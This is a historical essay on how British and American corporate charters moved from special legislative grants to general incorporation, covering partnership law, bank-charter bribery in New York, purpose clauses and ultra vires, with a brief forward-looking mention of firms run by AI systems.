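# Restrictive Corporate Charters, General Incorporation and AI-Run Firms

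## What a corporate charter does and how incorporation became a routine filing

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own or run it. It can own land, sign contracts, borrow and sue in its own name, and it carries on when its members die or sell their shares. A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation and states its powers and limits. For a long time, anyone in Britain or the United States who wanted a charter had to ask the Crown, Parliament or a state legislature, which decided case by case what the new corporation could do, how much it could own and how long it could last. During the nineteenth century both countries opened incorporation to almost anyone who filed the right papers, and most of the old limits later disappeared.

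People went to some trouble to get charters, and the reasons are easiest to see from the position of those who had none.

### A bridge with 100 owners

Suppose 100 people each put in $500 to build a toll bridge. If they had no charter, an American court in the early nineteenth century would have treated them as partners. In *Locking in Capital*, Blair (2003) reconstructs the partnership rules of the time, largely from the treatise of the New York jurist James Kent. Most of these rules become more burdensome as the number of partners grows.

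A partnership could not hold land in its own name, so each of the 100 subscribers would have owned an undivided interest in the bridge. Any one of them could sign a contract that bound the other 99, and each was personally liable for the business's debts. Admitting a new partner required everyone's consent. A carter who wanted to sue over a broken axle had to name all 100 partners. The partnership could not sue one of its own members, because it would have been suing itself, though courts seem to have made an exception for larger associations trying to collect unpaid subscriptions.

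A partnership's worst difficulty was staying in existence. The death, insanity or bankruptcy of any partner dissolved it automatically. Unless the partners had agreed on a fixed period, any of them could also end it at any moment and force a division of the assets. Even with such an agreement, most American authorities let a partner leave early and pay damages. These rules suited large groups badly, because each added partner made dissolution more likely. If each partner has a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year, a firm of three has about a 3 percent chance of losing at least one that year, and a firm of 100 has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). That is a serious risk for a project such as a bridge, which may need decades of tolls to repay its cost.

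In 1823 seven men who wanted a charter for the Schuylkill Coal Company in Pennsylvania published a pamphlet, which Blair found in a Delaware archive, explaining why. They wanted to keep the coal land out of the ordinary laws of inheritance, free members from a partner's liability for debts, and have a corporate name that would survive changes of membership. If a partner died, they wrote, his interest might pass to infant children or scattered relatives, and work would stop while a court divided the estate. They knew that lawyers could build a substitute out of trusts and covenants, but "plain men of business" could not draft such documents, had trouble understanding them, and too often ended up in litigation over them.

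Another Pennsylvania coal venture, on the Lehigh River, had already tried operating without a charter, starting in 1818. It reorganised repeatedly, bought out one of its three founders and, in its last reorganisation, had to promise new investors that they would be paid dividends first. The legislature incorporated it in February 1822, noting in the act that the company was struggling to get subscriptions because it was unincorporated.

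### What incorporation adds

The most basic effect of a charter is to make the bridge subscribers' company a legal person. The company now owns the bridge, and the subscribers own shares in the company. When a subscriber dies, his heirs inherit his shares but have no claim to the bridge itself. The carter sues a single defendant, the company. A board of directors makes contracts for the company, and a subscriber who is not on the board cannot bind it.

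Incorporation also locks in capital. A shareholder can sell his shares to someone else, but he cannot demand his $500 back from the company. Blair reports that early charters and statutes typically barred members from withdrawing capital unless the company formally dissolved, and provided for dividends only out of profits. The directors decided how much profit to pay out and how much to keep for expansion. Blair thinks this ability to commit money for decades did more than anything else to make the corporate form popular in the nineteenth century. But lock-in restrained the members much more than the board. For example, the Boston Manufacturing Company, a textile firm that Massachusetts chartered in 1813 with $300,000 of capital, later paid a $90,000 dividend out of money it had just raised by selling new shares.

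Lock-in protects the bridge from its owners. Entity shielding, a term from Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, protects it from the people to whom its owners owe money. Say that one subscriber has run up private debts and cannot pay. How much can his creditors take from the bridge? Hansmann and colleagues distinguish three degrees of protection:

- Under weak shielding, the firm's own creditors get paid first, and the owner's private creditors may then claim against what is left. The modern general partnership works this way.
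- Under strong shielding, neither an owner nor his private creditors can force the firm to pay out his portion. This is the rule for business corporations. The creditors can take his shares, but they cannot break up the bridge to get at its value.
- Under complete shielding, private creditors have no claim on the firm's assets at all, as with a charitable trust.

Hansmann and colleagues argue that the subscribers could not arrange this for themselves by contract. Each subscriber would have to persuade every present and future private creditor to give up any claim on the bridge. The company could then borrow more cheaply, and all 100 subscribers would share that gain, but the extra cost of private credit would fall entirely on the subscriber who had asked for the waiver. Each subscriber therefore has a reason to skip the waivers and let the others obtain theirs, and the other 99 are unlikely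 to find out. Only a rule of law that binds private creditors without their consent solves the problem.

Limited liability is the same protection in the other direction. Owners can lose what they put into a company, but they do not owe its debts. This one people can largely arrange by contract, because the company's agents can write into each loan that the lender will look only to the company's assets, and the owners share both the benefit and the cost. Wright (2009), in *Rise of the Corporation Nation*, describes a colonial example, the Philadelphia Linen Manufactory, which had no charter but had its creditors sign away any claim on the stockholders personally. (A traveller hurt when the bridge collapses has signed nothing, so contract cannot limit what the owners owe him.)

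Limited liability came to the corporation late and unevenly. An 1809 Massachusetts law on manufacturing companies gave shareholders unlimited liability, while New York's law of 1811 made them responsible "to the extent of their respective shares". New York courts eventually took this to mean double liability, under which a shareholder could lose his investment and then owe the same amount again, according to *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt 2017), a study of American general incorporation laws for manufacturers up to 1860. California did not adopt limited liability until 1931. *The development of English company law before 1900* (Turner 2017) lists limited liability as one of five key characteristics of the corporation, alongside separate personality, transferable shares, delegated management and ownership by investors. That list fairly describes the form as it ended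 up, but many early American corporations did not have all five.

Scholars disagree about which of these features businesses wanted. Hansmann and colleagues put entity shielding first. They give less weight to lock-in against the members themselves, since partners had long made enforceable promises not to withdraw before a set date, and they say a corporation differs from a partnership only in degree on this point. The difference seems large for a bridge with 100 owners, because damages from a departing partner would not restore the business once it was broken up. The Schuylkill pamphlet also gives Blair some support, because its writers worried about heirs and, as she points out, never mentioned members' creditors. Still, seven men lobbying one legislature are thin evidence of what American businesses in general wanted, and by 1832 a leading treatise described limited liability as frequently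 the main reason to incorporate.

Whichever account is right, the state had to supply at least part of what made a charter valuable. In *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*, Zhang and Morley argue that strangers will pool their money in one company only if a state is strong enough to enforce the same rules on all of them, since whatever one owner takes out of turn comes from the rest. China enacted a modern corporation statute in 1904, but almost no businesses used it for decades, which Zhang and Morley attribute to the weakness of the Chinese state. They concede that their six historical cases cannot prove the thesis. But if something like it holds, a government that grants charters can ask for terms in return, because it has something business owners want and cannot make for themselves.

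### Two routes to a charter, and three limits

Governments have granted charters in two ways. The first is the special act, a statute that creates or amends one named corporation. The resulting charter is called a special charter. The bridge promoters would petition their legislature, which would pass a law stating the company's name, location and line of business, and sometimes its authorised capital, number of directors and stockholders' voting rights. According to Wright's figures, American legislatures had created some 20,000 corporations this way by 1860.

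Under general incorporation, a standing law lets anyone who meets its conditions form a corporation by filing a certificate with a government office, instead of petitioning the legislature. The corporation exists once the office records the certificate. Filing was appealing because petitioning could be slow and expensive, and because legislators who chose which firms to favour attracted bribes. The older method remained available for a time. Foreman-Peck and Hannah (2015), in *UK Corporate Law and Corporate Governance before 1914*, stress that Britain's Companies Acts passed between 1844 and 1914 covered only the companies that registered under them, not companies with their own act of Parliament.

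By either route, lawmakers could attach limits to the charter, and three of these recur throughout the history:

- A purpose clause (in Britain, an objects clause) states what business the corporation may carry on, so that a company chartered to run a bridge may not open a bank.
- A capital cap sets a legal maximum on the stock the corporation may issue or the property it may hold, say $50,000 for the bridge.
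- A term fixes the number of years for which the charter runs before it expires or the government renews it.

### From 1600 to 1900

The move from royal favour to routine filing took most of three centuries, and Britain and the United States did not keep in step.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | England | The Crown charters the East India Company, which trades at first with capital that members divide up again after each voyage. |
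| 1650s | England | The East India Company makes its capital permanent and its shares freely transferable. |
| 1720 | Britain | During a stock market boom that collapses later in the year, Parliament passes the Bubble Act, which appears to outlaw the sale of shares in unchartered companies. |
| 1800 | United States | Business charters issued to date number only about 335, on a count that Blair cites, most of them from the preceding decade. |
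| 1811 | United States | New York passes a general incorporation law for manufacturers. |
| 1825 | Britain | Parliament repeals the Bubble Act. |
| 1837 | United States | Connecticut opens incorporation to any lawful business. |
| 1844 | Britain | Parliament lets companies incorporate by registering. |
| 1860 | United States | Of 32 states and organised territories, 27 have a general law for manufacturers, by Hilt's count. |
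| 1896 | United States | New Jersey adopts a permissive corporation law to attract companies from elsewhere. |
| 1899 | United States | Delaware follows New Jersey. |

In the United States, restrictions on corporations lasted for several decades after general incorporation laws arrived. New York's 1811 law let anyone incorporate on fixed terms, which included all three of the classic limits. It listed the industries that a company could enter, capped capital at $100,000 and gave each company a life of 20 years. The legislature had taken these terms more or less from the special charters of the years just before.

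Nor did legislatures pass the earliest general laws out of any principled attachment to free enterprise. They wanted particular industries. New York wrote its 1811 law when trade with Britain was breaking down and the country was short of manufactured goods. In 1814, with the two countries at war, it passed another for privateers, the private ships that governments licensed to capture enemy vessels. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026) treats that act as deliberate industrial policy. (It also ranks the act as the second general incorporation statute in American history, though Hilt lists an Ohio law from 1812.)

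Britain moved to general incorporation later but then left companies much freer. Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux (2017), in *Contractual Freedom and Corporate Governance in Britain*, find that its general law gave companies extraordinary freedom to set their own internal rules. American legislatures removed their limits more slowly, but most eventually did so. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, notes that state legislators gave up control over private business voluntarily, which governments rarely do. Perhaps the limits had outlived their use, or perhaps companies had found so many ways around them that there was little left to defend. The difference matters to any legislature that might want such limits again, whether for an ordinary company or for one whose everyday business decisions AI systems make. The second explanation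 would raise doubts about whether a limit written into a charter can hold against a firm that has strong reasons to escape it.

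## Granting charters one at a time by special act

At independence, nobody in the United States had a right to form a business corporation. Under English law, which also applied in the colonies, incorporation was a special privilege, and a group that acted as a corporation without a proper grant could lose its powers at any time, as Davis explains in *Corporations in the American Colonies* (1917). Royal governors, proprietors and colonial assemblies had all made such grants. After the Revolution, state legislatures made most of them, passing a special act for each new company.

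The power to refuse a charter helped legislators impose limits, but it also gave them something valuable to hand out, and some used that power to benefit themselves or their party.

### From petition to subscription books

Promoters began by petitioning the legislature of the state where they wanted to do business. Wright finds that in an ordinary case they mainly spent money on paper, postage and publicity, and time on collecting signatures and seeing a bill through. If a committee took up the petition, it drafted a private bill, which concerns a named person or organisation instead of the public at large. The committee reported the bill to the full house, and the corporation existed in law once both houses had passed the bill and the governor had signed it. Hamill (1999) notes in *From Special Privilege to General Utility* that some of these bills gave the company a monopoly or the power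 of eminent domain, which let it take private land in return for compensation.

A newly chartered corporation usually had no money. The act typically named its first directors, and often commissioners as well. The commissioners opened subscription books, in which investors signed up for shares, then decided how many shares each investor would get and collected the first payments. The shareholders later elected their own directors.

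Bank promoters in New York had particular trouble obtaining charters. Bodenhorn (2006), in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*, traced their petitions using the *Albany Evening Journal*. Between 1830 and 1837 the Assembly, the lower house, received 535 petitions for bank charters. Its committees drafted 236 bills from them, the Assembly passed 134, and 53 became law, or about one for every ten petitions. Legislators granted 12 charters in 1836 and none in 1837, when the Assembly had 54 petitions before it. Promoters who failed could try again at the next session, so probably more than a tenth of bank projects eventually succeeded.

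Most other businesses had an easier time. Wright thinks many early promoters, perhaps most, got their charters quickly and cheaply. Small companies got charters more easily than large ones, and a toll bridge, whose public benefit was obvious, got one more easily than a mine. Promoters who wanted to compete with the state, or with a company in which the state owned shares, had to spend more. A bridge over the Delaware River needed charters from both New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which raised the cost but usually did not double it.

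A company that outgrew its charter had to go back to the legislature for an amendment. In many states, legislators passed at least as many amendments as new charters. To save work, they copied old charters and kept blank forms, so the terms of a "special" charter were often fairly standard.

### The charter of the Bank of North America

The Bank of North America, in Philadelphia, got one of the first business charters that Americans granted on their own authority. The charter's terms were simple, but the bank's origins were unusual. Congress acted before any state did, and investors subscribed for shares before the bank had a charter.

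In the summer of 1780 the American army was without rations, and the paper dollar had sunk to about two cents. In May 1781, as Baldwin (1903) recounts, Congress voted to charter a national bank on a plan by the merchant Robert Morris, as soon as investors had subscribed $400,000 in coin. By the end of the year they had subscribed $70,000. Morris, who by then ran the government's finances, subscribed for about a quarter of a million dollars on behalf of the United States, and within two years private investors had taken over those shares. Congress treated the subscription as full and incorporated the bank on December 31, 1781, on these main terms:

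| Subject | Term | Privilege or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | A corporation named "The President, Directors and Company of the Bank of North America" | Privilege: it could sue, own property and outlive its members |
| Starting capital | $400,000 in coin, in shares of $400 each | Limit: Congress would grant no charter until the subscription was full |
| Maximum capital | $10 million, with any increase up to that point left to the directors | Limit |
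| Banknotes | Federal and state governments would accept the bank's notes for taxes and other dues | Privilege |
| Competition | Congress asked each state to forbid other banks until the war ended | Privilege, in any state that agreed |

The privileges helped the bank much more than the limits restrained it. The ceiling on capital was 25 times the starting amount. *Scale and Scope in Early American Business History* (Sylla and Wright, 2024) puts the bank's authorised capital in 1812 at $830,000, about a twelfth of that ceiling. In 1782 Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania each granted the bank a charter with the wartime monopoly that Congress had recommended. Almost at once the bank began paying dividends of 13 and 14 percent a year. In return for these privileges, the government had a source of credit in the last stage of the war.

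Founders could also write rules about how a company governed itself. A century earlier, William Penn had chartered the Free Society of Traders, a land and trading company for his new colony of Pennsylvania. It gave subscribers one vote for £50, two for £100 and three for £300 or more. Only subscribers who lived in Pennsylvania or owned 1,000 acres of inhabited land there could cast more than one vote, which kept absentee investors in London from gaining control. Penn also made the society lord of a manor and gave it three seats in the provincial government, but neither privilege had any practical effect. The society sold English goods on credit to buyers who did not pay, and within a few years it had almost stopped trading.

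### What the public got in return

The best argument for granting charters one at a time is that a legislature can ask each company for something specific. A turnpike company, for example, got the right to take land and charge tolls in return for building the public a road. Bodenhorn notes that New York voters liked such companies but also demanded oversight, to keep them from abusing their power over landowners or departing from the approved route. States regularly capped the tolls, interest rates or dividends of companies that had a monopoly or seemed likely to have one.

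The legislature could also tailor the terms of each charter. States often promised a bridge company that nobody else could build within a set distance for a set number of years, because investors would hesitate to fund a bridge that a rival could undercut. In 1799 New Jersey gave one company the sole right to sell maps of the state for 15 years. The surveys were expensive and anyone could copy the finished map, so the grant worked much like a copyright. Special terms could also go against the owners. New York's bank charters often took away shareholders' limited liability if the bank failed through fraud or incompetence.

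States also raised money from charters. Legislatures increasingly charged companies a fee for the charter, called a bonus, or taxed them afterwards. Before the Civil War, banks supplied about a fifth of the average state's revenue, but in New York their share exceeded a tenth in only one decade. Bodenhorn gives two possible reasons: New York had relatively little banking for its size, and the party members who held the charters may have resisted sharing their profits with the treasury.

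No legislature could demand whatever it liked in return for a charter, because promoters had other options, three of which Wright describes. They could wait for a friendlier session. They could go to another state, as the founders of the Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures did when they chose New Jersey. The Jersey Bank was nominally based in Jersey City but did most of its business from an office on Wall Street, and it later incorporated in New York to avoid New Jersey's tax on bank capital. Promoters could also start without a charter and imitate one by private contract. The Bank of New York ran that way for about seven years, and a New York fire insurer, the Mutual Assurance Company, did so for eleven.

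States forbade unincorporated associations to carry on banking, or at least to issue notes, so a would-be banker needed a charter far more than a manufacturer did. That may be one reason so many of the known bribery cases involve banks.

### Monopoly, bribery and party favour

Americans of the 1780s and 1790s complained constantly that corporations were monopolies. Wright shows that they used the word for almost any kind of market power, and that few charters promised a company that it would have no competitors. William Findley, a Pennsylvania critic of the Bank of North America, admitted that the bank might not be a monopoly in the strict legal sense but insisted it was one "in the common sense". Morris answered that the bank's stockholders were too numerous and varied to act as one, and that anyone could buy in. Pennsylvania revoked the bank's charter in 1785 and granted another in 1787.

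The complaint about monopoly had more force when a legislature granted only one charter, or very few. Critics came to see that competition from a second bank would restrain the first better than direct regulation could. In Wright's view, the fear of monopoly therefore led to more corporations. But legislators who controlled access to a profitable business had reasons to keep charters scarce.

By the early 1800s, New York promoters were paying for votes. When the Merchants' Bank of New York City was seeking its charter, it came out that one state senator had promised two others shares in the bank, guaranteeing they could resell the shares at a large profit once the bill passed.

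The biggest scandal came in 1812. The Bank of America's Federalist promoters wanted a charter with $6 million of capital from a legislature that the rival Republicans controlled, so they hired two prominent Republicans as lobbyists. In March Governor Daniel Tompkins suspended the legislature for 60 days and accused five of its members of taking bribes. Prosecutors charged several of the bank's agents, and one of them, a former clergyman, went to the state penitentiary. But the two leading lobbyists went free after the main witnesses, a senator and the speaker of the Assembly, refused to testify. Soon after the legislature returned, both houses approved the charter.

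In the cases whose details became public, the usual bribe was a promise of free shares if the charter passed. Most petitions failed, so a promoter who paid cash up front would probably have lost it. Promised shares cost him nothing if the bill failed, and they gave the legislator a reason to help it pass. Some lawmakers did not regard the shares as bribes because, unlike cash, they carried risk. A state law barred legislators from voting on a charter in which they had a personal interest. Bodenhorn found members who accepted shares in return for their influence and then abstained from the vote.

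New York tried to stop bribery over bank charters by making them harder to grant. Its constitution of 1821 required a two-thirds majority in both houses for any bank charter. Supporters expected only deserving applicants to get through, while critics replied that promoters would just have to persuade more legislators. The rule's effect on bribery is unclear, but new banks became rare. The legislature chartered 12 between 1821 and 1828, and none in four of those years. By the end of 1828, 30 of the state's 40 banks had charters that would expire within five years.

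The next reform came in 1829 from Martin Van Buren, the governor and future president, who led the political machine that opponents called the Albany Regency. His Safety Fund Act required banks with new or renewed charters to pay 6 percent of their capital into a common fund that would repay the creditors of any bank that failed. Legislators worried less about bad bankers once other banks were covering the losses, and they granted 64 new charters by 1836. An early version of the plan would have let anyone open a bank. Bodenhorn argues that Van Buren dropped that part because charters were one of the party's best rewards for supporters.

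The commissioners who ran the subscription books handed out much of that reward. In 1836 more than 500 people applied for shares in the Jefferson County Bank of Watertown. The nine commissioners, five of them from Van Buren's party, took 250 shares each, the legal maximum, and seven other men took 7,695 between them. Those sixteen people got 83 percent of the bank's 12,000 shares. City bank shares regularly sold for 25 to 30 percent above face value, so an allocation was probably worth a good deal as soon as a man received it.

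Many of the bribery stories come from the *Albany Evening Journal*, an opposition paper that had a motive to print them. The Jefferson County figures are better evidence because they come from the state's bank commissioners, whom the Regency had appointed. The commissioners thought the case typical. In 1837 the legislature ordered that shares in future banks be sold at public auction and limited each buyer to five on the first day, but it never chartered another bank. The next year it opened banking to anyone who met the terms of a general law.

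The names in the charters provide a second measure of favouritism. Bodenhorn (2017), in *Opening Access*, collected nearly every New York bank charter from 1791 to 1836 and looked up the political careers of the first directors. More than a third of the earliest banks' directors served in the state Assembly, a fifth served in the Senate, and a tenth were judges. By the early 1830s the share of assemblymen had fallen to a fifth, and 20 years into the new system it was below an eighth. These figures show how close banking and politics were, but they don't prove that any particular director got his board seat as a favour. In the 1790s the same small group of wealthy men would probably have supplied both the bankers and the politicians anyway.

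Americans of the time called this sort of thing corruption. Wallis (2004), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American Political and Economic History*, argues that before about 1850 people worried mainly about what he calls systematic corruption, in which politicians manipulate the economy to create rents (profits higher than open competition would allow) and use those rents to stay in power. By the 1890s, "corruption" had its modern meaning, in which business interests corrupt politicians.

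The Bank of America's lobbyists were corrupt in the modern sense of the word, and the Regency was corrupt in the older sense. Bodenhorn found that the Regency's leaders did not enrich themselves, because they understood that voters would turn on them if they did. Prosecutors can try to punish bribery, but they would have struggled to find a crime in the Jefferson County allotment, where each commissioner stayed within his legal maximum. As long as legislators chose who got a charter, a party in power could use charters to reward its supporters. In Wallis's account, the states moved firmly towards open entry in the 1840s.

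The Massachusetts record suggests that special acts did not have to work this badly. Its legislature also chartered banks one at a time, and until 1811 the Federalists kept banking almost entirely to themselves. The Republicans then won control, chartered banks for their own side and threatened not to renew the Federalist charters that were about to expire. The Federalists regained power in 1812 and renewed them. According to research by Qian Lu and Wallis, reported in Bodenhorn's later paper, the two parties then seem to have reached an unspoken understanding that charters would depend on the promoters' qualifications and the local demand for credit. Between 1810 and 1837, bank capital per person rose from about $14 to $55 in Massachusetts and from about $8 to $16 in New York. The two legislatures used much the same procedure, though other differences between the states could explain some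 of the gap.

According to Hamill, the legal historian James Willard Hurst put less blame on corruption and thought special charters lasted as long as they did mostly because legislatures were inefficient. New York's banks were especially lucrative and operated under an especially disciplined party machine, so they are a poor guide to how a rural bridge company got its charter.

### How many charters, and for what

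Wright counts 319 business charters before 1801, only 29 of them from before 1790. Blair cites a slightly higher total of about 335. Wright worked from two older lists and the statutes of individual states, and he left out acts that revived an old charter or recognised a company from another state. The colonial count also depends on definitions, since Wright finds eight business corporations and Baldwin finds six.

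A charter was only permission to start a company. Wright found evidence that 15 of the 319 chartered companies never opened for business. He found ample traces of activity for most of the others, but he did not check them systematically.

By 1812 the total had passed a thousand corporations, according to Sylla and Wright, who ranked that year's 500 largest. France had chartered 13 and Prussia eight. The table compares the mix of businesses in the two counts.

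| Type of business | Charters before 1801 | 500 largest in 1812, by number | 500 largest in 1812, by authorised capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and insurers | 62 (19%) | 44% | 72% |
| Turnpikes, bridges and canals | 209 (66%) | 32% | 14% |
| Manufacturers | 7 (2%) | 20% | 11% |
| Other | 41 (13%) | 4% | 3% |

Manufacturing clearly grew after 1800, but part of the apparent shift from transport to finance arises because a list of the 500 largest companies leaves out many small turnpikes and bridges. Sylla and Wright took their capital figures from the acts of incorporation, so the figures show how much each company was authorized to raise, not how much it raised. New Jersey's Washington Turnpike Company, for example, could raise between $7,500 and $300,000, and the list ranks it by the higher figure. The Bank of the United States ranked first, although it was already winding up because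 Congress had refused to renew its charter.

*The Period of the Special Charter* (Evans 1948) contains the standard series for the years up to 1875. Evans compiled annual counts for eight states where incorporations were numerous: Connecticut, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania. He found that incorporation came in long waves, from 1800 to 1821, 1821 to 1843 and 1843 to 1861, with perhaps a fourth that ended in the late 1870s. His figures are good for tracking these broad movements but not for estimating a national total, because only New Jersey's series covers the whole period, and some of the others count only special charters, some only filings under general laws, and some both.

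Evans stopped in 1875 because by then constitutional bans on special charters had become common, and Hurst wrote that such acts disappeared after about that date. Hamill's research team went through the session laws of the states that still allowed them and found 19,998 more, granted between 1875 and 1996. Some years of data were missing, so the true number is above 20,000. (Her figure cannot simply be added to Wright's 20,000 business charters before 1860, because it also covers public corporations.)

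### Public agencies or private ventures

Historians disagree about what these early corporations were. In the 1940s Oscar and Mary Handlin described the corporation as one of the tools a state used to promote the common good, and Seavoy (1978) takes a similar view in *The Public Service Origins of the American Business Corporation*. Seavoy argues that a corporation had to be important to the general welfare to deserve a charter. Legislators at first applied this test to towns, charities and, at the broadest, public utilities, but by the 1810s they were also applying it to manufacturers.

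Wright counts 3,884 people who helped form corporations in the 1790s. He argues that these promoters chose the corporate form when it offered them more, after costs, than a partnership would. In his view, most charters just allowed a company to compete with other businesses.

Historians disagree about this partly because they have different corporations in mind. Between 1790 and 1810 New York gave more charters to churches, schools, libraries and other non-profit bodies than to any other kind of organisation. Historians who include these bodies will find that many charters had a public purpose. Wright leaves them out because he is studying business, but about three quarters of his 319 companies ran roads, bridges, canals or waterworks. Their owners wanted a profit, and legislators had good reason to think that the public would benefit too. Wright also finds that obviously useful companies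 got their charters more cheaply, which suggests that legislators cared about public benefit, though they did not insist on it.

Bodenhorn's compromise is that the public-service description fits New York fairly well in the first years of the nineteenth century, but that by the second quarter companies that mainly served their owners were getting charters too. The Jefferson County Bank may well have lent money to people who needed it, but the men who divided up its shares were not treating it as a public agency.

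When a legislature created a company to build a particular road, the limits in its charter followed from that job, and a turnpike company that opened a bank had plainly gone beyond it. Once legislators were granting charters to people who simply wanted to make money, they needed another basis for deciding which business a company could enter.

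## Limiting what a corporation may do: purpose clauses

The narrowest purpose clauses allowed a company to do only what served a single bridge at a named crossing. Other businesses needed broader clauses. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) quotes New York's 1807 charter for the Phoenix Insurance Company, which let the directors write fire, marine, inland transport and life policies. That was broad for an insurer, but it would not have allowed the company to enter an unrelated business such as cotton milling.

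General incorporation laws let founders write the purpose clause themselves, but at first they had to choose from a short list of industries. Connecticut's 1837 law covered "manufacturing or mechanical or mining or quarrying or any other lawful business". Founders still had to specify a purpose, and Pollman thinks the legislators probably did not mean to include banks, which needed a special act. Pennsylvania's more cautious 1836 law required the attorney general and the governor to examine each certificate, and the governor could refuse one if he doubted that the business was lawful. By 1875 general laws tended to allow any lawful business, with exceptions such as railroads and banks.

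Most modern clauses are as broad as the law permits. Walmart's purpose is "any lawful act or activity" for which Delaware allows a corporation. Starbucks's clause mentions coffee and espresso bars, but only after authorising every business that Washington State permits. Kaja (2025), in *Corporate Purpose and Commitment Issues*, collected these examples and remarks that if someone shuffled such clauses among their companies, a reader would struggle to tell what any of them did. (Starbucks would be easy to spot.)

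### How ultra vires works

In an 1804 case about a Providence insurance company, the U.S. Supreme Court called a corporation "a mere creature of the act" that created it. A corporation had only the powers in that act, and anything beyond them was ultra vires. On a strict view of the doctrine, a bridge company that agreed to buy a brewery had made no contract, though its directors might have committed no crime.

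A shareholder could ask a court to undo the purchase. The state could bring quo warranto proceedings to take away the power the company had usurped or, in a bad case, its charter. The parties to the contract could also use the doctrine against each other, sometimes with strange results.

The Utica Insurance Company, in upstate New York, went into banking. The state's supreme court held that the company's charter did not allow this and ordered it to stop. In *Utica Insurance v. Scott* (1821), the company then sued on the security it had taken for a loan, and the court held that the security was void. Another borrower won on the same ground in *Utica Insurance v. Hunt*, where the judges left open whether the company could recover its money by some other form of action. If it could not, the borrowers would keep the money without having to repay it.

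Companies could also use their own lack of power as a defence. In *Mygatt v. New York Protection Insurance Company*, an insurer had sold a policy for a cash premium. When the policyholder made a claim, the insurer replied that a mutual company had no authority to sell policies for cash, so the policy was void. The defence succeeded at trial, and the appeal judges had to examine the charter's wording to decide whether it was right.

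| Who raised the charter limit | What that party could get | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder | A court order against the unauthorised act | Often the other party to the deal |
| The state | An end to the unauthorised business, or to the charter | The company's shareholders |
| The company, when a customer or supplier sued it | Release from its own promise | The customer or supplier |
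| A customer or borrower, when the company sued him | Release from his promise | The company's shareholders |

In a contract dispute, the loss tended to fall on whichever side had performed first and now needed a court's help, even if that side had done nothing wrong. The insurer's policyholder, for example, had paid his premium, while the insurer had, by its own account, broken its charter.

### Kaja's study of royal charters

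Historians usually describe early purpose clauses by quoting a few of them, but Kaja's *Refraiming Corporate Purpose*, a preliminary draft from 2024, covers all 1,041 royal charters that the British Crown has granted since 1155. Because the Crown still grants charters, Kaja could compare the organisations that sought one before and after registration became an easy alternative in the mid-nineteenth century.

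Kaja counted the words in the organisations' names, as the Privy Council Office lists them, and sorted the names into industries by keyword. "Company" was the most common word before 1856. After 1856 it dropped off the list of most frequent words, although the Crown granted more charters than before. It appears in only 44 of the later names, and 33 of those belong to livery companies, the City of London's trade guilds. The other frequent words in the full list suggest universities, schools and hospitals. Kaja concludes that royal charters kept their public character and suggests that profit-seeking businesses probably went to the registrar instead.

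He also cites Butler's figures on petitions for companies in 1825, which show that approval was much easier to get for something obviously useful. Of 104 petitions for town improvements such as gas and waterworks, 73 passed, as did 108 of 146 for roads, canals and railways. Only 11 of 47 petitions for other purposes succeeded.

The word counts are based on companies' names, which do not show how tightly a purpose clause restricted them. The Weavers' Company would have the same name whether its charter confined it to weaving or let it do anything. Kaja acknowledges that the official titles are often longer and may need separate analysis, but even a full title would not show how restrictive the charter was. He also interprets public purpose so broadly that almost any applicant who paid the Crown would qualify. The weavers received the first charter on his list after agreeing to pay money to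 the king, and he treats this match between their interests and the Crown's as serving the public.

Kaja studied the Massachusetts Bay Company, which Charles I chartered in 1629, to find out whether the Crown enforced the limits it set on companies. The company could trade, make laws and govern settlers, and it owed the Crown a fifth of any gold and silver it found. The charter did not say where the company had to be based, so its leaders moved the whole government to New England. They set up a mint there and passed laws that conflicted with England's. The Crown got the charter revoked in 1684, after a dispute of about 22 years.

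Kaja admits that politics played a part, but he thinks the formal grounds matter more than the motive. The Crown argued that the company had exceeded its charter, and on this view a king who only wanted to crush resistance would have found something quicker than a lawsuit. This seems too charitable, because the king had good reason to want a court's approval before he took over a colony's government. The case is also weak evidence about ordinary businesses, because coining money and passing laws are things that governments do. It does show that the Crown could hold a corporation to its charter when it cared enough. But Kaja found no revocation by the Crown after the reign of Charles II, which ended in 1685, perhaps because companies kept to their charters or perhaps because the Crown stopped checking.

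### The water company that opened a bank

Yellow fever struck New York City in 1798, and many people blamed the water. Joseph Browne, a doctor, proposed piping in clean water from the Bronx River for about $200,000. The city council preferred to keep the project in public hands. But Browne's brother-in-law was Aaron Burr, a leading member of the state Assembly. Ferguson and Poole (2020), in *Dirty Water*, describe how Burr persuaded the mayor and council to accept a private company with $1 million of capital, and then had a different bill sent to a special committee of three, which approved it the next morning.

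The new Manhattan Company had $2 million of authorised capital. Its charter allowed it to put any surplus into public stock, other stock, or "monied transactions or operations" that broke no law. The charter did not specify how much capital the waterworks required, so in practice the company decided what counted as surplus. It spent $100,000 on water, or 5 percent of its capital, and opened a bank on Wall Street in September 1799. It dropped the Bronx River plan and used wells in the city, some in unsanitary places. Its reservoir held 100,000 gallons instead of the planned million. Its pipes were hollowed-out pine logs, which froze in winter, and few households signed up.

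Accounts differ on whether Burr sneaked the clause through. Gerard Koeppel, who has written a history of the city's water supply, says in an article on the history site Bunk that companies then always had a single purpose, and the article adds that no assemblyman contested the clause on record. The bank's own history, *Bank of the Manhattan Company, Chartered 1799*, describes a great effort to defeat the charter because of the clause. The bank had an interest in showing that legislators knew what they were voting for. Both accounts could be true, since bills often meet opposition that the official record omits.

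As one safeguard, the legislature gave the company ten years to supply "pure and wholesome water" to every resident who agreed to its terms. If it failed, the charter said, "the said corporation shall be dissolved". Lawmakers later extended the deadline to 1818. The state's attorney general eventually took the company to court, and in 1832 the New York Supreme Court, in *People v. President*, found several faults with his case.

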